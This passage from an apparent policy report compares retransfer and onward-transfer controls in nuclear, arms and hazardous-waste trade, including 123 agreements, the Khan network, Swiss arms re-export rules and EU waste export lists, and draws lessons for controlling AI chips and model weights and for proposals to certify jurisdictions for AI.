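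Nobody has published a full count of onward returns. *To Scare People* (Bochenek, 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, finds that the United States sent more than 500 people to African countries without a meaningful chance to object, and that some of those countries sent people on to places where they risked persecution or torture. Researchers interviewed 24 people sent to six countries, according to Human Rights Watch's summary of the report, *US* (2026). These interviews are enough to establish that chain refoulement has happened, but not to estimate how often.

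The same research found that many people, perhaps most, had no practical option but to go home despite the danger. A receiving country can cause this without deporting anyone, by detaining people or refusing them legal status until they agree to leave. A ban on forced onward removal, like the one in Britain's treaty with Rwanda, would not necessarily prevent these returns.

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to continue these removals without first giving people a meaningful opportunity to explain why they feared torture in the third country. Immigration officials then issued guidance that allowed removal with as little as six hours' notice. In September 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously held the policy unlawful because it gave people too little notice and no proper chance to contest their removal. The government had 90 days to appeal and said the removals would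 continue in the meantime.

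## Supplier consent to retransfer in nuclear and arms trade

Governments that export nuclear goods and weapons often require buyers to get their consent before transferring them to anyone else. This lets the exporter decide on each later transfer when it is proposed, without having to predict which countries will still be trustworthy in 20 years.

### American nuclear cooperation agreements

American companies can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel to a country only after the United States concludes a "123 agreement" with it, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation* reports that the government has negotiated such agreements with 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international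 nuclear inspectorate.

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* lists the nine conditions that the Act sets for nuclear cooperation agreements. The partner may not pass on nuclear material or classified nuclear data without U.S. consent. It must also get U.S. approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material, because both can produce the explosive material for a bomb. IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting of nuclear material) must continue permanently. If the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied and any plutonium or enriched uranium made with it.

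If an Argentine utility wants to sell spare American nuclear fuel to Brazil, Argentina needs American consent unless the United States has already given it, even though both countries have nuclear cooperation agreements ("123 agreements") with the United States. Personal data can be sent to a country covered by an adequacy decision without requesting such consent.

Requesting consent for each transfer is slow, so the United States gives some trusted partners consent in advance. Its 1988 agreement with Japan let Japanese utilities send spent fuel to named plants in Britain and France for reprocessing without a new request for each shipment. The encyclopedia article *Section 123 Agreement* reports that Euratom, the European nuclear community, has automatic rights to reprocess, India has advance consent, and China needs approval for each request. For retransfers, advance consent amounts to a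 short list of approved destinations for one kind of material and one purpose.

A supplier has less bargaining power if the buyer can go elsewhere. Saudi Arabia long argued that it could turn to China or Russia, which have different standards. The 123 agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 lets it enrich uranium and reprocess nuclear waste. Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that, unlike the Biden administration's plan, the agreement does not include an Additional Protocol, which would allow snap IAEA inspections. Competition may not be the only reason for the softer terms, since the US Department of Energy also expects a partnership worth billions of dollars. The agreement should take effect in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

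### The same assurances from the next recipient

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their export rules, began in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each member applies them through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, according to the group's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

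The guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contain a general rule on retransfer. If country A sells reactor equipment to country B, B must promise that the next recipient will give the same assurances that A required. If B then passes the equipment to country C, C must rule out any use in nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards and protect the equipment against theft. C must also promise that any country it passes the equipment to will give the same assurances.

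This general rule does not require B to ask A for permission. The guidelines add a consent requirement for three kinds of retransfer:

- any retransfer from a country that does not itself insist on safeguards over all of a buyer's nuclear material
- enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plants, and the equipment and technology for them
- heavy water and material usable in nuclear weapons.

For ordinary reactor equipment, the supplier country trusts the recipient to choose the next buyer as long as the recipient applies the same safeguards policy to its own exports. A rule on AI could similarly distinguish between intermediary countries that have their own onward-transfer rules and those that don't.

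The assurances also cover equipment that B makes using A's technology. An older version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* required the supplier's consent to retransfer an item "or any replica thereof" if the buyer's country did not follow the guidelines. Without such wording, B could keep the original machine and export copies without A's consent.

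Enrichment plants face a stricter test. The buyer's country must be party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully comply with it, have no serious unresolved safeguards breach, report effective export controls to the UN Security Council, and commit to IAEA safety standards, among other criteria. These criteria are public and cover safety as well as diversion. Even when they are met, suppliers of established enrichment technology should transfer a plant only under conditions that prevent the buyer from replicating it, so that the buyer can run the machines without learning how to build them.

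The guidelines also tell suppliers to consider restraint if poor export and transshipment controls in the buyer's country create a risk of unauthorised retransfer. Each government judges when controls are poor enough to create that risk.

### Part 810 and its list of approved destinations

An engineer can export nuclear know-how by explaining a reactor design to a foreign colleague. The US Department of Energy controls such assistance under its Part 810 regulations. Companies can share most reactor technology with "generally authorised" destinations without applying, but they must report it. They need specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy to share it with other countries.

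Until 2015 the regulations contained a restricted list, and companies could share this technology with any country not on it. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2013) proposed reversing this and pointed out that the list still included Yugoslavia, which no longer existed. The list also included Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, although all three had since signed 123 agreements.

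The stronger reason for switching to an approved list was how each type of list treats unlisted countries, since officials could have fixed those entries by editing the old list. Under a restricted list, a new or overlooked country gets open access until officials add it. The final rule, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), cited the creation of new countries and the threat of proliferation in countries with limited ability to deal with it. An approved list excludes such countries until officials find a reason to admit them.

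The department considers whether a country has a 123 agreement, full IAEA safeguards, a satisfactory record as a nuclear trading partner and membership of non-proliferation treaties and regimes. It describes these as examples, so a country that meets them all is still not entitled to a place. It also rejected the argument that treaty membership should be enough.

Industry groups complained that 77 destinations would lose general authorisation. The department replied that most of them, such as Belize, Liechtenstein and Nepal, had no civil nuclear programme, and that companies' confidential reports showed minimal trade with the group. The contractor EnergySolutions objected that, by making the change, the United States was telling countries with long records of safe operation that it now saw them as a potential liability. The department kept the list and promised to process applications faster.

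Companies can still export to unlisted countries if the Secretary of Energy finds that the proposed transfer is not "inimical to the interest of the United States", with the State Department's agreement and after consulting three other agencies. Applications often stall while the foreign government prepares its non-proliferation assurances. China and Russia are unlisted, partly because neither has been open enough about the line between its civilian and military programmes, but the Energy Department has approved many exports to both. Sensitive technology such as enrichment needs specific authorisation for every destination.

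The department changes the list in response to events, but not automatically. In 2015 it dropped Thailand because its 123 agreement had expired. Norway's agreement had also expired, but the department kept it on the list because Norway and the United States were negotiating a new one. The department added Ukraine on the condition that companies give ten days' notice before starting any activity there, because the Ukrainian government did not control all of its territory. The notice gives officials time to stop a transfer to an occupied region without removing the whole country from the list.

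The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 810* now lists 49 countries and territories and the IAEA. The list includes Cyprus, which the AI Diffusion Rule put in its restricted group. A Department of Energy (2025) rule added Singapore in November 2025, a year before BIS marked it as a diversion risk for AI chips. A country's suitability as a partner can differ by technology, so a future list for AI could not simply copy the nuclear one.

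### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory and secretly sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. For the Libyan order, his associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, hired the Malaysian engineering company Scomi Precision Engineering to make parts. Scomi shipped the parts to Dubai in 2002 and 2003, and traders there sent them on.

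In October 2003 the American and British governments had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. The Malaysian company that made the parts said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this.

| Step | Missing control |
|---|---|
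| Netherlands, 1970s: Khan takes centrifuge designs and suppliers' names from a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco | Effective limits on which employees could see secret designs |
| Pakistan, from the 1980s: Khan offers designs and equipment to foreign governments | Effective state supervision of the laboratory's exports |
| Malaysia, 2001–2003: a factory makes centrifuge parts and exports them | A comprehensive export licensing law, and an independent check on what the parts were for |
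| Dubai, 2002–2003: traders receive the parts and ship them to Libya | Effective controls on transit and re-export |
| Libya, until 2003: the government builds a secret programme while a party to the NPT | Stronger inspection rights to look for undeclared sites |

Retransfer consent would not have stopped the Malaysian shipments. The parts were new copies made from stolen designs, so no government had supplied them or had a right to refuse their next transfer. Malaysia and the Emirates were also outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the shipments could go ahead without a licensing officer seeing an application. Intelligence agencies exposed the network.

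Later reforms dealt mostly with intermediary countries. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to adopt controls against nuclear proliferation. The same year, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a "catch-all" control on unlisted items that might go to a weapons programme. In 2005 it made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for supplying nuclear goods. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed one in 2010.

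### End-user certificates and checks after delivery

In the arms trade, a buyer usually signs an end-user certificate, which names the final user and often includes a promise not to pass the weapons on without the exporting government's consent. A dishonest buyer can forge a certificate, or sign one and ignore it.

Switzerland asks for a "non-re-export declaration" when it exports weapons. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on War Materiel* lets the licensing authority reserve the right to inspect the weapons on site if the risk of diversion is higher than usual. For large volumes, the buyer's government must make the declaration in a diplomatic note, so a breach becomes a matter between states. If there is evidence of a breach, the authority can take precautionary measures, and the economics ministry decides whether to revoke the licence.

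Private dealers are harder to hold to a promise because reselling is their business. Switzerland tightened its rules after investigating ammunition bought by a Polish company, which was allowed to resell it only to certain kinds of customers in Poland. The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* reports that dealers must now declare in writing that they will resell small arms and ammunition only in their own country or to final recipients in named third countries.

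Inspectors can compare the serial numbers of rifles or armoured vehicles with the export licence. Ammunition is harder to check because armies use it up, and missing rounds may have been fired in training or sent to a war. The checks also require staff and can offend friendly governments, so Switzerland doesn't inspect deliveries to a list of partner countries.

### Switzerland's refusals over Ukraine

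Germany bought Swiss-made 35 mm ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft tanks decades ago. In 2022 it asked Switzerland for permission to give about 12,400 rounds to Ukraine, which was using Gepards against Russian drones. Switzerland refused in June and again in November. It also refused Denmark's request to send 22 Swiss-made armoured vehicles, as well as requests from Spain and the Netherlands.

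*No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research, 2022) explains the government's reasoning. Neutrality law required Switzerland to treat Russia and Ukraine equally, and Swiss law barred arms supplies to any country in an international armed conflict. Officials therefore could not consider which side had started the war or that the ammunition was for air defence.

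The consent right worked as a control. Germany kept a decades-old promise that it badly wanted to break, and its vice chancellor said publicly that he could not understand the refusal. A government that cared less about its reputation as a buyer might have sent the ammunition anyway.

Switzerland was much more flexible about components. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022) describes its decision to keep letting companies export parts for anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons to Germany and Italy, even if the finished weapons might go to Ukraine, as long as the Swiss share of the value was below 50%. This resembles the American de minimis rule but has a higher limit. German factories could therefore put Swiss parts into new weapons for Ukraine while old Swiss ammunition stayed in German depots.

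Customers responded by avoiding Swiss suppliers. The Netherlands stopped buying Swiss weapons and Germany excluded Swiss manufacturers from a large order, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*. The German company Rheinmetall, which had long made much of its medium-calibre ammunition in Switzerland, built a production line for Gepard ammunition in Germany. Rheinmetall's *Made in Germany* (2023) states that the company expanded its supply chain to keep the Swiss share as small as possible. Rheinmetall had an order for 300,000 rounds, about 24 times the amount Switzerland had blocked, and shipped the first batch in September 2023.

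The export figures are weaker evidence of harm. Swiss arms exports fell 27%, or 258 million francs, in 2023, but the end of a 194-million-franc contract with Qatar may explain up to three-quarters of that. They fell another 5% in 2024, then rose 43% in 2025 while the old law was still in force, largely because of sales to Germany. Europe was rearming quickly, so Swiss companies may still have sold less than they would have under looser rules.

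### The new Swiss law

Switzerland's parliament amended the War Materiel Act in December 2025, and left-wing parties and campaign groups forced a referendum. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters approved the amendment, according to The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*. The government decides when the amendment takes effect.

The change favours 36 partner countries. The list had 25 when parliament voted, but in May 2026 the Swiss Federal Council added Iceland and the ten EU members not yet on it. It justified the additions in *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026) by noting that all of these countries follow the same export control principles as Switzerland.

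The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) reports that buyers will no longer have to promise not to send weapons to conflict zones. But under Article 18 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Loi fédérale sur le matériel de guerre* (2026), the government may still demand a non-re-export declaration, previously a standard term of sale, if foreign policy, neutrality or security requires one. iDNES.cz's *Švýcaři v referendu rozhodli o uvolnění pravidel pro vývoz zbraní* explains that it could do so if weapons sold to a partner were likely to end up in Ukraine.

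The government will also have to approve exports to partner countries, even those at war, unless circumstances are exceptional and Swiss interests require a refusal. In March 2026, under the old law, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Iran conflict* (2026) that Switzerland could not authorise arms exports to countries involved in that war, including the United States. The government says that under the new law a partner at war can receive weapons only if it does not use them in that war. That condition is not in the amended article, so a buyer cannot be sure how strictly officials will apply it.

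For other countries, the government can set aside the usual licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances. If it does so for a particular case, it must inform parliament's security committees within 24 hours. An exception made by general ordinance lasts at most four years, and the government can renew it only once.

Opponents of the new law argued that Swiss weapons could now reach bloody wars without any control. Germany's ambassador said there was still "no guarantee" that his country could freely use the Swiss weapons it bought. The new rules do not apply to past sales, so they do not release the 12,400 rounds that started the dispute.

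### Counted goods and copied weights

Retransfer consent suits goods that inspectors can count. IAEA inspectors can compare the fuel at a reactor with the operator's records, and a missing fuel assembly needs an explanation. Inspectors can also count AI chips and compare them with records, although smugglers can move the chips between inspections.

An inventory would reveal much less about model weights than about nuclear material, because a host in country B that secretly gives a copy to a company in C still has its own copy to show an inspector. The right to demand the return of supplied goods, which the United States has under its 123 agreements, is also much less useful when the holder can return one copy and keep another. To detect a retransfer, the supplier would need records of who had access to the file and how much data left the building.

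Two ideas from the nuclear rules apply better to AI. The wording on replicas and derived equipment could extend a supplier's conditions to fine-tuned and quantized versions of a model, although the supplier would have to prove where a suspicious model came from. A supplier could also follow the rule on enrichment plants and let a customer use a model without enabling the customer to reproduce it, for example by giving only remote access or supplying the weights in sealed hardware.

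Governments can examine nuclear exports one at a time because there are relatively few, but a popular model may have millions of users. Case-by-case consent is realistic for licences to hold the weights and perhaps for large resellers, while consent for ordinary customers would have to be given in advance.

Strict retransfer conditions could also drive customers away from an AI supplier, as they did with Swiss ammunition. Rheinmetall needed about six months and a new factory line to replace that ammunition, but a customer who finds the conditions on an American model too strict can download an open-weight one the same day, if a weaker model is good enough.

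## Country lists and facility audits in the hazardous waste trade

A company that exports hazardous waste often pays to get rid of it, so unlike most sellers of nuclear fuel or ammunition, it has little reason to care what happens after delivery. The cheapest offer may come from someone who will dump the waste. Governments have responded by requiring the importing country's consent and by dividing countries into those that may receive waste and those that may not. From 2027, the European Union will also require independent audits of the plants that receive it.

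### The layers of the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention of 1989 is the main treaty on the hazardous waste trade and has about 190 parties. Governments negotiated it after several scandals in which companies from rich countries dumped toxic waste in poorer ones.

The Basel Convention's basic procedure is prior informed consent. If a Belgian chemical company wants to send used solvents to a recovery plant in country B, the governments of B and any transit countries must first receive a written description of the shipment. The solvents cannot leave until B has agreed in writing. B can refuse, set conditions or ban such imports. The United States has never ratified the convention but uses similar paperwork. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the Environmental Protection Agency sends the exporter a letter recording the terms on which the importing and transit countries have consented.

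Consent gives little protection if officials in B are corrupt or don't understand what they are accepting. The convention therefore also bars the exporting state from allowing a shipment, even if B has consented, when it has reason to believe that B will not manage the waste in an environmentally sound way. The EU's 2024 Waste Shipment Regulation requires whoever caused an illegal shipment to take the waste back or arrange other treatment, and to pay for it.

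Parties may not trade hazardous waste with non-parties, because an exporter could otherwise send waste to a country that had accepted none of the convention's duties. Article 11 allows an exception if the two sides have a separate agreement that is no less environmentally sound than the convention. The United States, a non-party, trades with other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under such an agreement. The non-party rule gives governments a reason to join, and some proposals for AI treaties include similar limits on trade.

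The strictest rule is the Ban Amendment, which the parties adopted in 1995 and which took effect in December 2019 for states that had ratified it. It prohibits exports of hazardous waste from OECD and EU members and Liechtenstein to all other countries, whether for disposal or for recovery, and the importing country cannot waive it by consenting. The EU has its own version of this ban, which the European Commission (2021) called the most important of its export prohibitions on waste. The division between countries is crude, because it treats Singapore, which is rich and has modern incinerators, the same as countries with hardly any treatment plants.

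### The Probo Koala and waste sold as used goods

In 2006 the commodity trader Trafigura washed low-grade petrol products with caustic soda aboard a chartered tanker, the *Probo Koala*, which left a toxic residue. A contractor in Amsterdam began unloading the residue as "slops", the ordinary washings from a ship's tanks, but tested it after complaints about the smell and steeply raised its disposal price. Trafigura had the waste pumped back on board. In August a company in Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, took more than 500 cubic metres for a small fraction of the new Amsterdam price. Its lorries dumped the waste around the city.

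More than 100,000 people sought medical help, and the Ivorian authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste. Trafigura denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious illness, and in 2009 settled the claims of about 30,000 people without admitting liability. A Dutch court fined the company €1 million in 2010 for illegally exporting the waste and concealing its dangers in Amsterdam.

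The Netherlands and Côte d'Ivoire were both parties to the Basel Convention, but nobody had asked the Ivorian government for its informed consent. Labelling the waste "slops" made it easier to skip this step, because the convention leaves waste from the normal operation of ships to other treaties. The Abidjan contractor had received a licence only weeks earlier, but it had no plant that could treat the waste, which a site visit before the delivery would have shown.

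Exporters of old electronics can avoid the consent requirement more simply, by labelling them as second-hand goods. A working second-hand television is not waste, so it needs no consent, while a broken one may be hazardous waste. Officials can't easily tell the two apart in a full container. The *Person in the Port Project* (Odeyingbo, Nnorom and Deubzer, 2018) examined used electronics arriving in Lagos in 2015 and 2016. It estimated imports at about 60,000 tonnes a year, mostly from the EU, and found that at least 19% of the devices tested did not work. Some of these were probably repairable, and Nigeria has a large repair trade, so the figure does not measure fraud, but it suggests that exporters were not testing much of what they sent.

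The 2024 regulation lets the Commission set criteria for telling used goods from waste in particular trades. Marek Balt, then a member of the European Parliament, had proposed a stricter default in an amendment recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Marek Paweł BALT related to 2021/0367(COD)*. Under his amendment, officials would have treated an item as waste and required an audit of its destination where the distinction created a risk of evasion.

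### Trackers in old computers

Customs records cannot show how much waste leaves under a false description. The Basel Action Network, an American campaign group, tried to find out by hiding GPS trackers in 314 old computers, printers and monitors in ten EU countries. Its volunteers left them mostly at official collection points. The group reported in *Holes in the Circular Economy* (2019) that 19 devices, or 6%, had left the country where it placed them. It judged that 11 of these exports, to countries including Ghana, Nigeria, Pakistan and Thailand, were probably illegal.

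This is strong evidence that equipment leaves the official system, because the group knew each device's condition and starting point, but it is weaker evidence of how much leaves. The 314 devices were not a random sample, and even if they had been, 11 cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 6%. A tracker also gives only a location, so it cannot show whether somebody repaired the printer or burned it for its metal. The proposals to track AI chips have the same limitation.

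### Displacement to the next open destination

When one country bans waste imports, the waste often goes to another that will accept it. China had received about 45% of the world's plastic waste imports since 1992, according to Brooks, Wang and Jambeck in *The Chinese import ban and its impact on global plastic waste trade* (2018). China banned most of these imports from January 2018. Shipments to Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam rose sharply within months, and all three governments introduced restrictions that year. Interpol reported in 2020 that criminals were sending illegal shipments through several transit countries to hide where the waste came from.

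The EU may now cause a similar shift. On 21 November 2026 it stopped exports of plastic waste to all countries outside the OECD. The European Commission's *EU bans plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam together took 628,000 tonnes in 2025. Türkiye took 510,000 tonnes, more than any other country. Gândul's *UE interzice din noiembrie exporturile de deșeuri din plastic către țările non-OCDE* notes that Türkiye is exempt from the automatic ban because it belongs to the OECD. If half of the three Asian countries' tonnage moved there, Türkiye's intake would rise by about 60%.

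The regulation partly addresses this. The Commission must monitor exports to OECD countries, including whether those countries ship European waste onwards, and it can prohibit exports to a country that cannot show it manages the waste soundly. Its first assessment, in September 2026, covered Türkiye. According to Gândul's *Ce țări vor putea importa deșeuri din UE după 2027*, the Commission found stronger laws and inspections, but also poor data on quantities, inconsistent enforcement and an unclear division of work between authorities. It did not conclude that Türkiye was mismanaging European plastic, and it plans another assessment by the end of 2028. Displaced plastic could arrive for two years before then, although the Commission can act sooner if it receives evidence of harm.

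### How a country gets onto the EU list

For non-hazardous waste such as paper, metal and glass, the regulation replaces open trade outside the OECD with an approved list. About 40% of the 32 million tonnes of waste that the EU exported in 2025 went to non-OECD countries. A government that wants to keep receiving such waste must ask, and must name the types it wants. It has to provide:

- a waste plan for its whole territory, with current quantities and treatment capacity and a ten-year forecast of both
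- laws on permits, pollution limits, inspections and the treatment of whatever is left after recycling
- proof that it has joined and carried out the relevant environmental treaties
- an enforcement strategy, with the number of inspections and the penalties imposed.

BIS published no figures of the last kind when it promoted the United Arab Emirates. The Commission must also consider whether European waste would displace treatment of the country's own waste. If it refuses an application, it must give the government its reasons, and the government can apply again.

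Approval covers only the types of waste named for that country, and it includes a condition on onward transfer. Suppose a plant in approved country B only sorts European scrap and sends it elsewhere for melting. The exporter may use that plant only if every later step takes place in B or in another country approved for the same waste. The EU therefore decides for itself which countries may receive the scrap next. The adequacy decision for Japan is weaker on this point because it accepts Japan's own list of equivalent countries.

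The Commission must update the list at least every two years. It can also act between updates if plausible information suggests that a country no longer qualifies. The country, which bears the burden of proof, then has two months to answer, or four if it gives good reasons for an extension. If its evidence is insufficient, the Commission must remove the country from the list without undue delay, and national authorities must withdraw the consents they have already given for the affected shipments.

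### Audits of the receiving plant

ERA, Malta's environment authority, tells companies that from 21 May 2027, exporters may send waste outside the EU only to plants that have passed an independent audit, even if the destination country is approved. The audit requirement also applies in OECD countries, unless the country has an agreement with the EU that recognises its plants.

The auditor must be independent of both the exporter and the plant, and a national body must have authorised or accredited it. The auditor checks the site as well as the documents. An audit is valid for two years, but an exporter that receives reliable information about a problem must order a new one at once, and must stop exporting to the plant if it fails. Exporters have to share their audit reports with competitors on fair commercial terms, so companies using the same plant do not each need their own audit. The Commission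 will publish a register of plants that have passed, but exporters using a registered plant must still prove compliance.

The exporter or the plant chooses and pays the auditor, and both want the plant to pass. Accreditation limits this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. For shipments that need prior consent, the plant must also confirm receipt of each delivery within three days. If the authority that approved the export has heard nothing 42 days after the waste left the EU, it must alert its counterpart in the destination country.

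### What each check can catch

An audit can find a plant with broken filters in a country with excellent laws. The Commission's national assessment would miss it, because that assessment covers legislation, statistics and enforcement across the whole territory. The regulation extends audits to OECD countries for this reason, and notes that the OECD's own rules require sound management but set no criteria for it.

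A national assessment can find problems outside the factory. A steel plant may melt scrap cleanly but send its toxic dust to a landfill that leaks into a river. It may also accept more scrap than it can process and sell the rest to backyard scrap dealers that nobody inspects. An auditor who visits every two years could notice the excess scrap in the accounts, but has no power over the landfill or the dealers. Only the country's own inspectors can supervise them continuously. Similarly, an AI auditor could discover that a data centre stores model weights carelessly, but could not stop the host government from ordering the staff to hand over a copy.

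EU rules on scrapping ships also set conditions on both the country and the facility. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)709*, the Commission proposed that ships that become waste in the EU go only to yards that are on a European list of approved facilities and in countries to which the Ban Amendment allows exports.

### The draft list of September 2026

| Date | Change in EU rules |
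|---|---|
| 21 November 2026 | Ban on exports of plastic waste to non-OECD countries |
| 21 May 2027 | Other non-hazardous waste may go only to non-OECD countries on the list, and audits become compulsory |
| 21 May 2029 | Earliest date on which non-OECD countries may apply to receive plastic waste |

By early December 2026 no country was on the list. The Commission had missed its 21 November deadline for adopting it, according to SteelOrbis' *EU delays publication of authorized waste export destinations*, and said it might finish by the end of the year. The European Parliament and the member states will then have at least two months to object.

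The European Commission had published a draft list of countries authorized to import EU waste in September, after assessing 32 applications. Of the 24 applicants for metal waste, the draft accepted only Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia and Ukraine. SteelOrbis' *EU publishes draft list of countries authorized to import EU waste* names India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan among the applicants refused. India could still receive waste paper, wood, glass, textiles and rubber, as Outlook Business' *India's Scrap Metal Imports From EU At Risk* reports.

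### Sound plants in excluded countries

Morocco objected that all its imported steel scrap goes to five licensed plants, which melt it directly in electric furnaces. It said it traces imports digitally and its environmental police inspect the plants. If this is true, auditors could answer most questions about where the scrap goes by visiting five sites. Under the draft, however, those plants could not buy European scrap whatever an audit found or whatever improvements they made, because eligibility depends on national law, which plant managers cannot change.

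The Commission replies that a country has to show control over the whole process. Its reasons for refusing individual countries are unusually specific, and they concern problems that a clean furnace would not solve. *European Commission proposes India, Pakistan scrap export ban* (Haas, 2026) summarises them. India had no comprehensive rules on emissions of heavy metals, dust and dioxins from treating steel scrap. Bangladesh had gaps in landfill safeguards and in the management of residual waste. Egypt supplied no figure for how much of its metal waste it recycles.

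Other reasons are less convincing. The Commission faulted India and Pakistan partly for not requiring a stable feed of material into shredders, a requirement that has more to do with efficiency than with the risk of dumping. A test like this can measure how closely a country's rules resemble European ones. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, allows different methods if they protect people equally well.

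Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Recycling Europe, which represents scrap sellers who would lose customers, warned that the regulation was turning into market protection for steel and aluminium producers, according to SteelOrbis' *Recycling Europe warns EU scrap export restrictions could undermine recycling industry*. The Commission's own reasoning gives the critics some support. Earlier in September it had dropped a planned 15% export duty on aluminium scrap, and Payne (2026) reports in *EU waste proposal would ban India from importing bloc’s metal scrap* that it argued the waste rules could achieve the same objective. Heavy metals are a real reason to examine scrap more strictly than paper, but a finding about another country's environmental standards is harder to trust when the authority making it also wants to keep the material at home.

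Excluded countries can at least learn what to change. In October, a month after the draft appeared, Egypt introduced new authorisation, certification and inspection requirements for scrap imports and sent the Commission more technical evidence. The timing suggests that Egypt introduced the requirements in the hope of getting on the list, though it is too early to know whether officials will enforce them.

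Where national rules are missing, regulators could also accept evidence about an individual plant. For exports of packaging, batteries and electronic waste, Britain's Environment Agency accepts a site's certificate under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, but only if the country does not regulate the site through permits. Accepting such evidence would help a well-run plant in a country with weak regulation, but the certificate does not cover what happens to the plant's residues elsewhere.

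The EU has been more willing to accommodate good plants in Switzerland. From May 2026 the regulation barred exports of mixed household waste for recovery. The Council of the EU (2026) acknowledged that this would cut off border towns from nearby Swiss treatment plants with high standards. The Commission proposed an exception in April, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June. Switzerland had a strong case on the merits, but neighbours inside the EU also needed its plants, an advantage that Morocco's steelmakers lack.

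## Proposals to certify jurisdictions for AI

Some researchers want an international body to judge how well each country supervises AI, so that no single exporter decides. Nobody has set up such a body, but the proposals are detailed enough to compare with older regimes. The European Union, for example, judges other countries' waste laws by its own criteria, and critics suspect it of commercial motives.

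### An international body that certifies states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify the states that meet them. The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Auditors would check whether a state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them.

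The organization would normally leave national regulators to supervise companies. International inspectors who examined the leading developers would probably learn how they train their models, and could leak those methods or lose them to hackers.

The proposal includes a sample standard, under which a certified state would have to require three licences:

- one for developing and deploying any model above a computing threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations, with regulators controlling the export and copying of its weights
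- one for companies that train models above a set amount of computation, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- one for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

The suggested threshold is a hundredth of the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, so it would cover many more models.

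Certified states would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. Such exports would require a certificate, but a government could still refuse them for other reasons.

The strongest version of the proposal makes these export restrictions a condition of certification. Suppose jurisdictions A and B are certified and D is not. B must itself ban exports to D, so a hosting company in B cannot lawfully pass on a model it received from A. If B stops enforcing the ban, it risks losing its certificate and its own supply of models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines similarly require each recipient to demand the same assurances from the next one.

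Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a treaty violator, and each would prefer that another did it. Trager and colleagues argue that certification reverses this problem, because trade with a violator would stop by default and governments would need political will to restart it. But they concede that if a few large markets left, others might follow until the arrangement weakened or collapsed.

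The import ban would be much harder to enforce than the export ban. A customs officer can ask where a chip is going, but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods, but does not explain how officials would trace AI through a supply chain.

### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how states supervise their airlines and airports and publishes the results, but it cannot ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries against ICAO standards and can bar their airlines from the United States or impose a milder penalty. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September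 2023.

Trager and colleagues cite as evidence that the ICAO regime works a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying has become much safer, but better engines, radar and training account for some of that, and the figures do not isolate the effect of auditing states.

The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. If a state falls short of key standards, other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry. Ships from compliant states may also face inspections and delays after visiting that state's ports. This resembles a condition on onward transfer because it gives shipping companies from compliant states a reason to avoid those ports.

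### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

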